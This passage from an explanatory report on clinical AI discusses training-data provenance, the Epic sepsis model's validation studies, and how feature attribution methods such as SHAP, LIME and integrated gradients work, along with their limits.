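| Dates | When the data come from, and what has changed since | Doctors may now treat chest infections differently |
| Who was included | Entry rules, and numbers by age, sex, ethnicity and illness | With few patients over 70, her score could be a poor guess |
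| Who was missing | Absent groups, and the reason | Patients who had declined intensive care may have no place in the data |
| Labels | What counted as the outcome, and who decided | A move to intensive care depends partly on free beds |
| Cleaning | Which values the developers filled in, changed or dropped | An old lactate result may stand in for a new one |

Churpek and colleagues supply much of this for their deterioration score, eCARTv5.

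Developers record provenance in several formats. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018. According to *Data-Centric Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2021), a datasheet covers a dataset's motivation, creation, composition, intended uses, distribution and maintenance, and is intended for people who build models. A model card is a short structured document stating a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) calls for medical documentation to also name the intended patients and care settings, and the illnesses and inclusion criteria of the development data. A model can draw on several datasets, so its model card may need more than one datasheet to support it.

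Alderman and colleagues present 29 recommendations from STANDING Together, a programme that consulted more than 350 people from 58 countries. Eighteen are for people who compile health datasets. They cover more medical detail than a general datasheet, such as whether a measurement is less accurate for some groups. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger, overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin, for example. The other 11 are for people who build or test models with the data. Under these, developers name in advance the groups that the model might serve badly and report its performance in each. Readers can use the dataset information to identify groups for which the model may be less accurate, but they need the developers' results to know how large the error is.

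### From the training data to the patient

One participant in Anik and Bunt's research looked at the data behind a university admissions model and imagined being an applicant from India. The participant reasoned that if only 1% of the data came from Indians, the model would not have learned about such applicants. The nurse might use the same reasoning to reassure herself that the model should do well for this patient, because it learned from many women in their seventies with chest infections and did well in tests.

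For that to follow, resembling the training patients has to mean having the same risk as they did. Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, express the requirement as

P_model(Y | X) = P_new(Y | X),

where X is the patient's features and Y is the outcome. The left side is the risk that the model gives to patients with features X, and the right side is the actual risk of such patients in the new hospital. Wan and colleagues sort the differences between datasets into three basic types:

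- Covariate shift is a change in the mix of patients, such as more people over 70, while the risk for any given X stays the same.
- Prior probability shift is a change in how common the outcome is, while the patients who have it look the same as before.
- Concept shift is a change in the risk itself for patients with the same X.

A table of ages and ethnicities can reveal only covariate shift, which may be harmless. A model that has learned the correct risk at every age stays accurate in a hospital with older patients. Concept shift can make a model inaccurate even if the two hospitals have identical patients. Suppose nurses in the training hospital counted breaths for a full minute, while nurses in the new one estimate them at a glance. A recorded rate of 24 then indicates different degrees of illness in the two hospitals. Wan and colleagues list several reasons why models fail elsewhere,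 including differences in coding, measurement error and predictors that a hospital cannot measure, none of which a demographic summary would show.

A demographic gap in the training data does sometimes matter. Alderman and colleagues cite a model for detecting acute kidney injury that performed worse for women because its training data had too few of them. A doctor who read about that imbalance beforehand would have had a reason for caution, but would have needed test results for women to know whether the model missed slightly more cases in women or twice as many.

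A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so its records don't show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A model trained on these records may therefore have the least evidence about new applicants who resemble those the lender refused.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. This disparity, a well-known failure of provenance in medicine, had nothing to do with who was in the data. Correcting it would have raised Black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

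The cause was the label, since the developers had trained the algorithm to predict health-care costs on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health-care system spent less on them at the same level of illness. Suppose two patients have the same four chronic conditions, but one costs $10,000 a year and the other, who struggles to get appointments, costs $7,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second patient as less needy.

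Such a model could pass every calibration test in the previous section if the testers also used cost as the outcome. More data from Black patients would not have helped, since the model would only have learned their lower costs more precisely. One line in the documentation saying that "risk" meant future cost would have helped, if it was read by someone who knew how unequal access to care was. Alderman and colleagues now ask for that line, and they use cost as their example of a risky proxy.

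Once the researchers identified the label as the cause, the fix was fairly simple. According to the business school Chicago Booth, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells health-record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model to predict sepsis. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic built and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, a figure that might well have reassured hospitals.

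Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on nearly 40,000 admissions to their hospital and published the results in 2021. They got an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model sent alerts for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

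Singh traced the discrepancy mainly to labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official US criteria and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. The original model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so some of its apparent predictive ability may have come from detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection. Wan and colleagues describe the general form of this error, called incorporation bias, in which the information used to establish the outcome overlaps with the predictors and makes a model look better than it is. Epic disputed the Michigan study. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it starts.

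Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, takes its labels from a clinical definition called Sepsis-3, and lets each hospital retune the model on its own past patients. Three groups published tests of it in 2026:

- Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a team that includes Singh, studied 227,091 encounters in four health systems that had all retuned it.
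- Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, studied 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, which had trained the model on its own patients.
- Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine, using the version without local tuning.

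| Version and test | Definition of sepsis | AUC per hospital stay | AUC per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Epic's own | Billing codes | 0.76–0.83 | – |
| 1, Michigan | Close to official criteria | 0.63 | – |
| 2, Epic's own | Sepsis-3 | 0.83–0.86 | – |
| 2, four health systems | Sepsis-3 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 (next 12 hours) |
| 2, Mass General Brigham | Three definitions | 0.85–0.94 | 0.84 (next 8 hours, Sepsis-3) |
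| 2, Tufts | Sepsis-3 | 0.86 | 0.62 (next 8 hours) |

Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, and the second performed better at every site. This time, Epic's figures were also fairly close to the results elsewhere. But the table shows how much "tested performance" depends on choices that a summary of the training data would leave out.

Dutta and colleagues tested one set of scores against different definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85 with a definition designed for public-health surveillance, 0.89 with Sepsis-3 and 0.94 with one based on a national quality measure. The number of patients counted as having sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. Even Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, counts only patients who eventually had cultures taken and received antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis was never treated is counted as not having had it.

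The gap between 0.86 and 0.62 at Tufts comes from two ways of scoring the same predictions. The per-stay method uses one score per patient: the highest in the eight hours before sepsis for those who developed it, and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later had sepsis. It also makes the model look better because patients without sepsis tend to go home within hours, leaving little time for a false alarm. The per-prediction method checks each hourly prediction against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is much closer to what a nurse with an alert wants to know. By this method, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. The better per-prediction results elsewhere may be due to local tuning, but the studies also calculated them differently, so the benefit of tuning remains uncertain.

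Even after local tuning, the same score meant different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the hospital in Michigan would have to send alerts at a score of 14 and the Emory hospitals in Georgia at 37. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising sepsis already present on admission than sepsis that develops in hospital, which would explain its weaker results at the two specialist centres. The patient on the ward has been in hospital for two days, so the model's average performance across all admissions may overstate how well it works for her.

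In the same studies, a group's share of the data was a poor predictor of the model's performance for that group. At Mass General Brigham, about 70% of the patients in the test were White and 12% were Black, and the local training data presumably had a similar mix. With the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUC was 0.88 for White patients and 0.92 for Black patients. At Tufts, patients over 69 accounted for a quarter of the stays and more than half of the sepsis cases, but the AUC for them was 0.75, compared with 0.86 overall. With an alert threshold of 25, the model flagged 32% of the patients over 69 who did not have sepsis, compared with less than 1% of those under 34. Older patients with and without sepsis are harder to tell apart because so many older patients are ill, and adding more of them to the training data might not change that. These figures are more useful for judging a prediction about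 a 71-year-old than the number of 71-year-olds in the training set.

### Tracing one score to particular cases

All of this describes a dataset as a whole. Training-data attribution instead tries to identify the past cases that influenced one output. The most direct way to measure a past patient's influence on the 0.30 score is to delete that patient's record, retrain the model and see how the score changes. Doing this for each of hundreds of thousands of patients would take far too long.

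Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Suppose a model has adjustable parameters and training has found the values that minimise its average error, or loss, over n cases. The effect of deleting a past case z on a new patient's score f(x) is approximately

change in f(x) ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The calculation has three steps.

1. Find ∇L(z), the direction in which the parameters would have to move for the loss on the past case to grow fastest. Without that case holding them back, they would drift this way.
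2. Multiply by H⁻¹, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. This gives the distance they would drift, given the pull of all the other cases.
3. Multiply by ∇f(x), which is how strongly the new patient's score responds to each parameter, and divide by n.

The simplest model gives every patient the average risk. With 10 past patients, 3 of whom deteriorated, its one parameter is 0.30. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1, and ∇L(z) for a patient who deteriorated is 0.30 − 1 = −0.70. The formula predicts that deleting her from the training data would lower the score by 0.07, to 0.23. The exact answer is 2/9, or about 0.22.

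With 10,000 patients, deleting one would change the score by only 0.00007, which is too little to be useful to a nurse. The approximation also assumes a smooth model with a single best set of parameters. Boosted trees need other methods because they are not smooth, since deleting a patient either changes a split or doesn't. Large neural networks have many sets of parameters that fit almost equally well, and retraining one from a different random start may change a score more than deleting a patient would. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones.

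*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) investigated who would use training-data attribution and found that model developers were the main group. They wanted stable results they could use for debugging, and they generally preferred attributions to groups of training cases rather than single ones. This preference makes sense, because a mislabelled batch from one hospital can shift a score noticeably even when no single patient's record does.

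Retrieving similar cases takes less computation and is easier to understand. The software runs every past patient through the model and saves an internal description of each. For a neural network, this is usually the list of numbers in one of its last layers. For boosted trees, it can be the list of end points the patient reaches, one per tree. The software then does the same for the new patient and displays the closest matches with their outcomes. If the model has 500 trees and a past patient reaches the same end point as the new patient in 430 of them, their similarity is 0.86.

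The matches did not necessarily produce her score, since the finished model calculates it from the trees without looking up past cases. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) solves this problem by passing a neural network's internal description of a case to a simpler model, such as one that takes a vote among the nearest past cases. The cases shown are then the ones that determined the answer.

Two patients can be close inside a model without being clinically similar, because training brings together patients whose differences don't help predict the label. A patient with pneumonia and one with a clot in the lung may both breathe fast and have a high lactate, so the deterioration model may treat them as nearly identical, although they need different treatment. Two patients may also match because somebody ordered a lactate test for both at two in the morning. Alderman and colleagues note that algorithms can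 infer race without being trained to, which might make two patients close for a reason no doctor would accept. A hospital could instead match patients on features its doctors choose, but those matches would reveal less about the model.

A handful of cases can also mislead by chance. If the patient's true risk is 30% and the nurse sees five past patients with exactly that risk, there is a 17% chance that none of them deteriorated. She might then ignore a justified alert.

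### What people do with the information

Few researchers have studied how people respond to training-data explanations. Anik and Bunt first interviewed 17 people about a prototype that presented facts from a datasheet as questions and answers. They then showed an improved version to 27 people, from beginners to those with machine-learning experience. It described the training data for four imagined systems that handled bail decisions, facial expressions, university admissions and voice recognition. The bail and facial-expression datasets had obvious flaws, such as small samples and lopsided demographics, while the other two were fairly balanced.

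Participants gave higher trust and fairness ratings for the balanced datasets than for the flawed ones. The median trust rating was 31 for the balanced datasets and 26.5 for the flawed ones, on a scale from 6 to 42. The median fairness ratings were 22.5 and 17.5, on a scale from 4 to 28. Some experts worried that the information would confuse laypeople, but the laypeople generally found it easy to follow.

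This is encouraging but weak evidence. No participant saw the systems without an explanation, so the study can't show what the explanations added. The participants rated their own trust and made no decisions that could turn out right or wrong, and none of the four systems was medical. Five of the 27 said that the mere presence of an explanation made them trust the system more, so a vendor could gain trust for a bad model by supplying long documentation.

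Eighteen participants named demographics as the most influential part, and one said that nothing else mattered without a large enough sample. Epic's first model had a large sample, with 405,000 encounters, but its labels were flawed, as were the cost algorithm's. A display that leads with bar charts of age and sex could draw attention away from the labels.

The closest medical evidence comes from *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (2023), which tested several kinds of explanation with health professionals and patients. The participants preferred one that compared a patient's values with those in the training data. Their preference doesn't show that the explanation improves decisions, and comparing a patient's blood-sugar level with other people's is different from judging whether the dataset suits the patient. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences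 of Training Dataset Explanations* (2023), Anik and Bunt themselves warn that explanations of training data can have negative effects, and propose studying those effects.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Detailed documentation can expose the people in a dataset, especially if they have rare attributes or if someone can link several datasets. Alderman and colleagues point out that in some countries a record of a person's sexual orientation could lead to prison or execution. They propose publishing proportions for groups instead of individual data. Proportions are enough for all six parts of a provenance record, but they work less well for very small groups, where even a count may identify someone. Members of those groups also have the most reason to ask whether the training data included anyone like them. Retrieval is harder to defend on privacy grounds because it shows one patient's history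 to another patient's nurse, who in a small town may recognise a neighbour from an age, an illness and a date.

Vendors may also regard their data as a trade secret. Alderman and colleagues accept that commercial interests can conflict with openness, but argue that a summary is valuable even if the data stay private, and that a developer who can't provide one should say so and explain why. Their argument is strongest for labels. Knowing that Epic's first model relied on billing codes would not have let a competitor rebuild it, but could have let a hospital predict where it would fail.

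Current practice is less open than that. Dutta and colleagues write that full details of how Epic developed the second version are available to its customers, which excludes patients and most independent researchers. Wong and colleagues cite a February 2025 video call with two people from Epic as their source for the company's own AUC figures. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the model.

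## What a feature attribution computes

Provenance describes the cases a model was trained on, but the nurse may want to know what raised this patient's score tonight. A feature attribution addresses this by assigning a number to each feature, usually shown in a bar chart with labels such as "lactate +0.125".

Suppose a simplified deterioration model has only two yes-or-no features, high lactate and fast breathing. It predicts a risk of 0.05 for patients with neither sign, 0.10 for patients with either one alone, and 0.30 for patients with both. The patient on the ward has both, so her score is 0.25 higher than that of a patient with neither. The question is how much of that 0.25 to attribute to lactate.

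Removing either the high lactate or the fast breathing alone lowers her score by 0.20, so the two effects sum to 0.40. Adding either sign to a patient with neither raises the score by only 0.05, so those effects sum to 0.10. Neither sum matches the actual rise of 0.25 because the two signs interact, and 0.15 of the rise appears only when both are present.

### The Shapley value

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved the same problem for players who have to divide the joint winnings of a game. The Shapley value of feature i is

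φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i, including the empty group.

- d is the number of features, and |S| is the number in the group.
- v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the patient's values and the rest have the values of a reference case, called the baseline.
- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the marginal contribution of feature i, or how much the output changes when i joins the group.
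- The fraction with the factorials is a weight. If the features switch from the baseline's values to the patient's one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of S switch before i.

Two features can switch in two orders, each with a weight of 1/2. If lactate switches first, the score goes from 0.05 to 0.10, a contribution of 0.05. If it switches second, the score goes from 0.10 to 0.30, a contribution of 0.20. The average is 0.125. Breathing also gets 0.125, and the two sum to 0.25. Each feature gets the 0.05 it adds on its own plus half of the 0.15 that is added only when both switch.

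Removing the high lactate would lower her score by 0.20. Its attribution is 0.125 because the attribution is an average that includes a situation she isn't in, where her breathing is normal.

A model that behaves differently can produce the same bars. Suppose another model gives 0.05 with neither sign, 0.175 with either one alone and 0.30 with both. Its attributions are again 0.125 each, but removing the high lactate now leaves a score of 0.175 instead of 0.10. If the alert threshold were 0.15, removing it would turn off the first model's alert but not this one's. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes extensions that report the joint effects of features separately, but eCARTv5's 97 features would give 4,656 pairs to report.

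### Compared with whom?

If the reference is instead a patient who breathes fast but has a normal lactate and a score of 0.10, the difference to explain is 0.20. Both patients breathe fast, so breathing gets 0 and lactate gets the whole 0.20.

The model and the patient are unchanged. The original attribution explains why her score is higher than that of a patient with neither sign, and the new one explains why it is higher than that of another patient who breathes fast. On a respiratory ward, where most patients breathe fast, a nurse would probably find the second comparison more useful. Every attribution is relative to a baseline, so a bar labelled "lactate +0.20" is incomplete unless the display also gives the baseline. Sarpong and Commey consider baseline dependence a fault only when researchers leave their baseline unstated or present the result as the one true answer.

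In practice, the baseline is often the average output over a set of past patients, and someone still has to choose that set. This patient's age and infection may get large shares if the set is everyone in the hospital, including people in for minor surgery, but almost none if it is other older patients with chest infections.

### Completeness and linearity

An attribution method is complete if its attributions always sum to the model's output minus the baseline output. Here, 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.30 − 0.05. A method is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the attributions for each. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses a narrower version of linearity, in which, if a model adds up one function per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The paper shows that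 having both properties limits what a method can reveal.

Linearity lets software explain each tree in a boosted-tree model separately and add up the results. This works for the sum s but not for the probability, because the conversion from s to probability is nonlinear. Software for boosted trees therefore often explains s. On that scale, the patient's score rises from −2.94 to −0.85, and each sign gets about 1.05, a number few nurses could interpret.

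Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies completeness and linearity, gives equal credit to features that always contribute equally, and gives no credit to a feature that never contributes. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that the proof applies only once someone has decided what v(S) means. Different reasonable choices give very different attributions, so the same prediction can have many Shapley values. The proof therefore doesn't show that any one of them is correct, though vendors could present it that way.

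### How SHAP fills in the missing features

With 97 features there are about 1.6 × 10²⁹ possible groups, far too many to try. SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations) is a family of methods for estimating the values with less work. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced it, including a version called Kernel SHAP that works with any model:

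1. Draw a sample of groups of features.
2. For each group, keep the patient's values for the features in it, fill in the others from past patients, and record the average output.
3. Fit a linear equation to these outputs, with one term per feature. Give the most weight to groups that contain almost no features or almost all of them.
4. Use the coefficients as the attributions.

If every possible group were included, the coefficients would equal the Shapley values exactly. For boosted trees, a later version called TreeSHAP calculates exact values from the structure of the trees, without sampling.

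In step 2, the software can draw the missing values from the overall population, or only from patients who resemble this one on the features already in the group. This choice can change the attributions. Suppose a model uses only lactate and gives 0.30 to patients with a high value and 0.10 to the rest. Half of all patients have a high lactate, and exactly those patients also have a nurse's note of concern, which the model receives but ignores. If the values come from the overall population, then for a patient with a high lactate, lactate gets 0.10 and the note gets 0. If they come from similar patients, each gets 0.05, because the note is enough to show that the lactate is high.

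Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the similar-patient approach, but to simplify the calculation they treated features as independent, which means drawing from the overall population. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that this approximation was better than the definition. They used an example like the one above, in which the definition gives credit to a feature that has no effect on the output. However, drawing from the overall population produces impossible patients. It might combine this patient's systolic blood pressure with someone else's higher diastolic pressure, and the model's output for such a case means little.

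Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a mortality model on 25,535 people without giving it their body mass index. Filling in feature values from similar people still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it is correlated with features such as waist size. That would mislead someone who wants to know which features the model uses, but it could help an auditor who suspects that a lender's model still depends on a characteristic the lender removed.

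They also tested both approaches on a model of loan default. When they replaced applicants' highest-ranked features with average values, predicted risk fell much faster with the overall-population ranking. The test favored that ranking, because for that kind of model the overall-population attribution is, by definition, the effect of replacing a feature with its average. The similar-patient approach did better at finding which of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, where the model was used only to learn about the data. The nurse's question is about the model, so the overall population seems the better default for her.

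### LIME, integrated gradients and heat maps

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates the model near one case. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the case, runs them through the model, and fits a linear equation to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The equation usually includes only a few features. In one of the paper's examples, sneezing and headache count towards a prediction of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

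The result depends on how fast the weights fall with distance. If a copy of the patient with one sign removed counts half as much as the original, and a copy with both removed counts a quarter as much, each sign gets 0.15. If the weights are a tenth and a hundredth instead, each gets about 0.19, close to the 0.20 that removing it would take off her score. LIME isn't complete, either. With the first set of weights, the two shares sum to 0.30 when the gap is 0.25, and the fitted equation gives her a risk of 0.28.

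Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), is for models whose output changes smoothly, such as neural networks. It doesn't work for boosted trees, whose output moves in jumps. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes. Looking only at the gradient for the case itself can miss an important feature. If a risk rises steeply with lactate and then levels off, the gradient for a patient on the level part is zero, even though lactate put her there. Integrated gradients therefore moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the patient's values x, and adds up the gradients along the way:

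IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here f is the model and α is the fraction of the distance covered. In practice, the software takes 20 to 300 steps. The method is complete and linear, but it can disagree with the Shapley value. Suppose a model's output is the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3 for the patient and both 0 for the baseline, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the line. The Shapley value gives each input half, because neither can raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". They also claimed that only their method satisfies certain conditions, but other researchers found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn supplied corrected proofs in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated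 Gradients Attribution Method* (2023).

For images, software can show attributions as a heat map, and different calculations produce similar-looking maps. A saliency map colours each pixel by its gradient. An occlusion map covers one patch at a time and records how much the score drops. Grad-CAM uses one of an image network's last layers, which calculates coarse grids of numbers that each respond to some pattern. It weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids together, drops negative values and stretches the result over the image. The colours do not sum to the score, and their edges are blurred because the grids are coarse, so they do not trace the edges of anything in the body. If the patient had a chest X-ray, a bright area over her right lung would show that something there was relevant to the score, but not whether it was fluid, an old scar or a monitor wire.

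Images also make the baseline harder to choose. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image, but their formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so black pixels receive zero attribution. The air around a collapsed lung appears dark on a chest X-ray, so the attribution could miss the area that matters. Sarpong and Commey recommend a blurred or average image instead.

### What an attribution does not claim

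An attribution does not show whether the prediction is right. The bars would be exactly the same at the second hospital, where patients scored 0.30 have a risk of only 0.15. Completeness guarantees that the bars sum to the difference between two of the model's outputs, even if those outputs are wrong.

An attribution also doesn't show that a feature caused the illness. Clinicians order a lactate test when they are already worried, and the test doesn't make the patient ill. Mistaking an attribution for a cause is especially dangerous with treatments. Suppose the patient moves to intensive care, where doctors give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to every patient in shock. Of these patients, 40% die, but 60% would die without the drugs. Of the patients who are not in shock, 5% die. A model whose inputs include vasopressor use but not shock will predict a risk of 0.40 for patients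 on the drugs and 0.05 for the others. Compared with a patient who isn't on the drugs, vasopressors get an attribution of +0.35, although they lower the risk of death by 0.20 for patients in shock. The attribution describes the model correctly, but a doctor who stopped the drugs because of it would cause more deaths.

Real models show the same pattern. In *Predicting mortality in intensive care unit patients with CAUTI*, a study of patients with catheter-related urinary infections, drugs of this kind ranked first among the predictors of death for every period. In *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of patients with serious brain conditions, both vasopressors and mechanical ventilation were associated with higher predicted mortality. The review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* warns that such variables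 may reflect how ill patients are or how they respond to treatment. Ordinary measurements can have the same problem. *Development and external validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of liver injury in sepsis, points out that blood pressure also depends on treatment, so a normal reading may mean only that the drugs are working.

A feature can get credit for helping to interpret another feature. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives a diabetes example in which a measurement rises both with the disease and with a separate factor. High values of that factor get negative attributions because they offer another explanation for a high measurement, much as a recent meal might explain a high blood-sugar reading. The negative attributions don't mean that the factor protects against diabetes.

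An attribution also does not show that changing a feature would help. *An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping* uses walking speed to predict cognitive decline, but warns that the feature's importance in the model does not mean that walking faster would prevent the decline. A positive attribution does not even imply that increasing the feature would increase the model's output, as Bilodeau and colleagues point out. For example, a heart rate of 38 could get a positive attribution against a baseline of 80, but raising it would lower the score.

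### Coefficients and counterfactuals

In a readable model such as a scoring system, a coefficient or a number of points shows what a feature does to every patient's score. For example, in the alternative model above, where each sign always adds 0.125, a sign's coefficient, its attribution relative to a patient with neither sign and the effect of removing it are all 0.125. These three values differ in the original model, where the signs interact.

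| Type of statement | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | High lactate adds 0.125 to anyone's score | How does the model treat this feature in general? |
| Attribution | High lactate accounts for 0.125 of the gap between her and a patient with neither sign | How does her difference from the baseline divide among the features? |
| Counterfactual | The score would be below 0.20 if her lactate were normal | Which change in the inputs would change the alert? |

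In the original model, normal breathing would also lower the score to 0.10, so she has two counterfactuals. Imrie and colleagues note that finding counterfactuals requires only the ability to run the model on altered inputs. They recommend changing as few features as possible and keeping the altered case realistic. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) treats the search as an optimisation problem, which makes it possible to prove that no smaller change would work.

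The problem with vasopressors affects all three statements. A readable model trained on the same patients would have a positive coefficient for the drugs, and the counterfactual would be that her score would fall if she were not taking them.

For a loan applicant, a counterfactual is often the most useful of the three, because making the changes it describes could change the lender's decision. If an applicant's low income and high debt interact as the patient's two signs do, correcting either might be enough for approval, but two equal attributions would suggest that both had to change. But US lenders must give refused applicants reasons, which are closer to attributions, and need not tell them what would have changed the decision.

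## How far feature attributions can be trusted

Suppose the nurse's screen shows "lactate +0.125" and "breathing +0.125", and the software has calculated both numbers correctly. She could still be misled in several ways. If she takes the numbers as a description of how the model treats lactate, they must be faithful to the model. If she expects a similar patient to get similar numbers next month, after the hospital has retrained the model, they must be stable. Her question may also be quite specific, such as whether the alert would stop if a repeat lactate came back normal, and she needs to be able to answer it from the numbers. Meeting one of these requirements doesn't guarantee meeting the others. For example, software that credited lactate with the whole score for every patient would be perfectly stable but useless and usually wrong.

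### Inferring the model's behaviour from the bars

People tend to read a positive attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the score, and one near zero as a sign that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such conclusions are unsafe for any complete and linear method, including SHAP and integrated gradients. They cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain rules had no effect on the survival result.

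In the simplest example, two models use only a patient's lactate, x, measured as the difference from the hospital average. One model is f(x) = x and the other is f(x) = −x. With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the model's output for the patient minus its average output. For a patient with average lactate, that is 0 − 0 = 0 in both models, yet a rise in her lactate would raise the first model's output and lower the second's. The zero correctly shows that her lactate doesn't set her apart from the average patient, but it doesn't show that the model ignores lactate.

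Patients far from the average have the same problem. Suppose two other models use only lactate, and both give the patient on the ward a risk of 0.30 at her value of 3.1. As lactate rises from 2.6 to 3.6, the first model's predicted risk rises from 0.25 to 0.35, while the second's falls from 0.35 to 0.25. Most patients in the baseline have values outside that range, so someone constructing the models can choose their outputs there to make both average 0.10 over the baseline. Lactate's attribution is then 0.30 − 0.10 = +0.20 in both models, although a slightly lower lactate would reduce her predicted risk in the first model and raise it in the second. The same method can combine any attribution with any behaviour near the patient, which is the core of the proof.

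Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a hypothesis test. A user wants to decide between two descriptions of the model near one patient, such as "the score rises with lactate" and "the score falls with lactate". She sees only the attribution, and she may apply any rule to it. The rule's specificity is the probability that it keeps the first description when that is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it picks the second when that is true. Both are worst cases, calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, and someone who always picks the second description gets 0 and 1. The theorem is that no rule can beat such guesses:

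specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

The two lactate models show why, since their attributions are identical and any rule based on attributions must treat them the same way. If the rule outputs "falls" with probability q, it is right with probability 1 − q about the first model and q about the second, and these probabilities always sum to 1.

The proof assumes that some of the baseline cases lie outside the range that the question is about, which is nearly always true. It also assumes that the models the user has to consider possible include ones that behave one way near the patient and another way further away. Neural networks easily satisfy this second assumption. Linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere. The user can recover that slope by dividing an attribution by the patient's distance from the baseline, unless the distance is zero. Boosted trees give steps instead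 of the slopes in the proof, but the lactate example works just as well with steps.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues address this partly by studying a very simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. They prove that at x = 1, with a suitable baseline, the attribution has the opposite sign to the model's slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

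They also tested neural networks on eight standard datasets: five tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of shellfish, and three sets of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starts and picked 20 test cases. They asked whether the attributions could show which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and which features the output was especially sensitive to. They found the true answers by shifting one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recording the outputs. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

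These tests show that ordinary training on real data doesn't reliably rule out the bad cases. They don't give an error rate for a deterioration model, because the networks were small and none of the datasets came from a hospital ward.

### Querying the model directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question exactly and running the model on altered inputs until there are enough results to answer it. Some questions need only one run. For example, in the two-feature model of the previous section, replacing the patient's high lactate with a normal value gives an output of 0.10, so the alert would stop.

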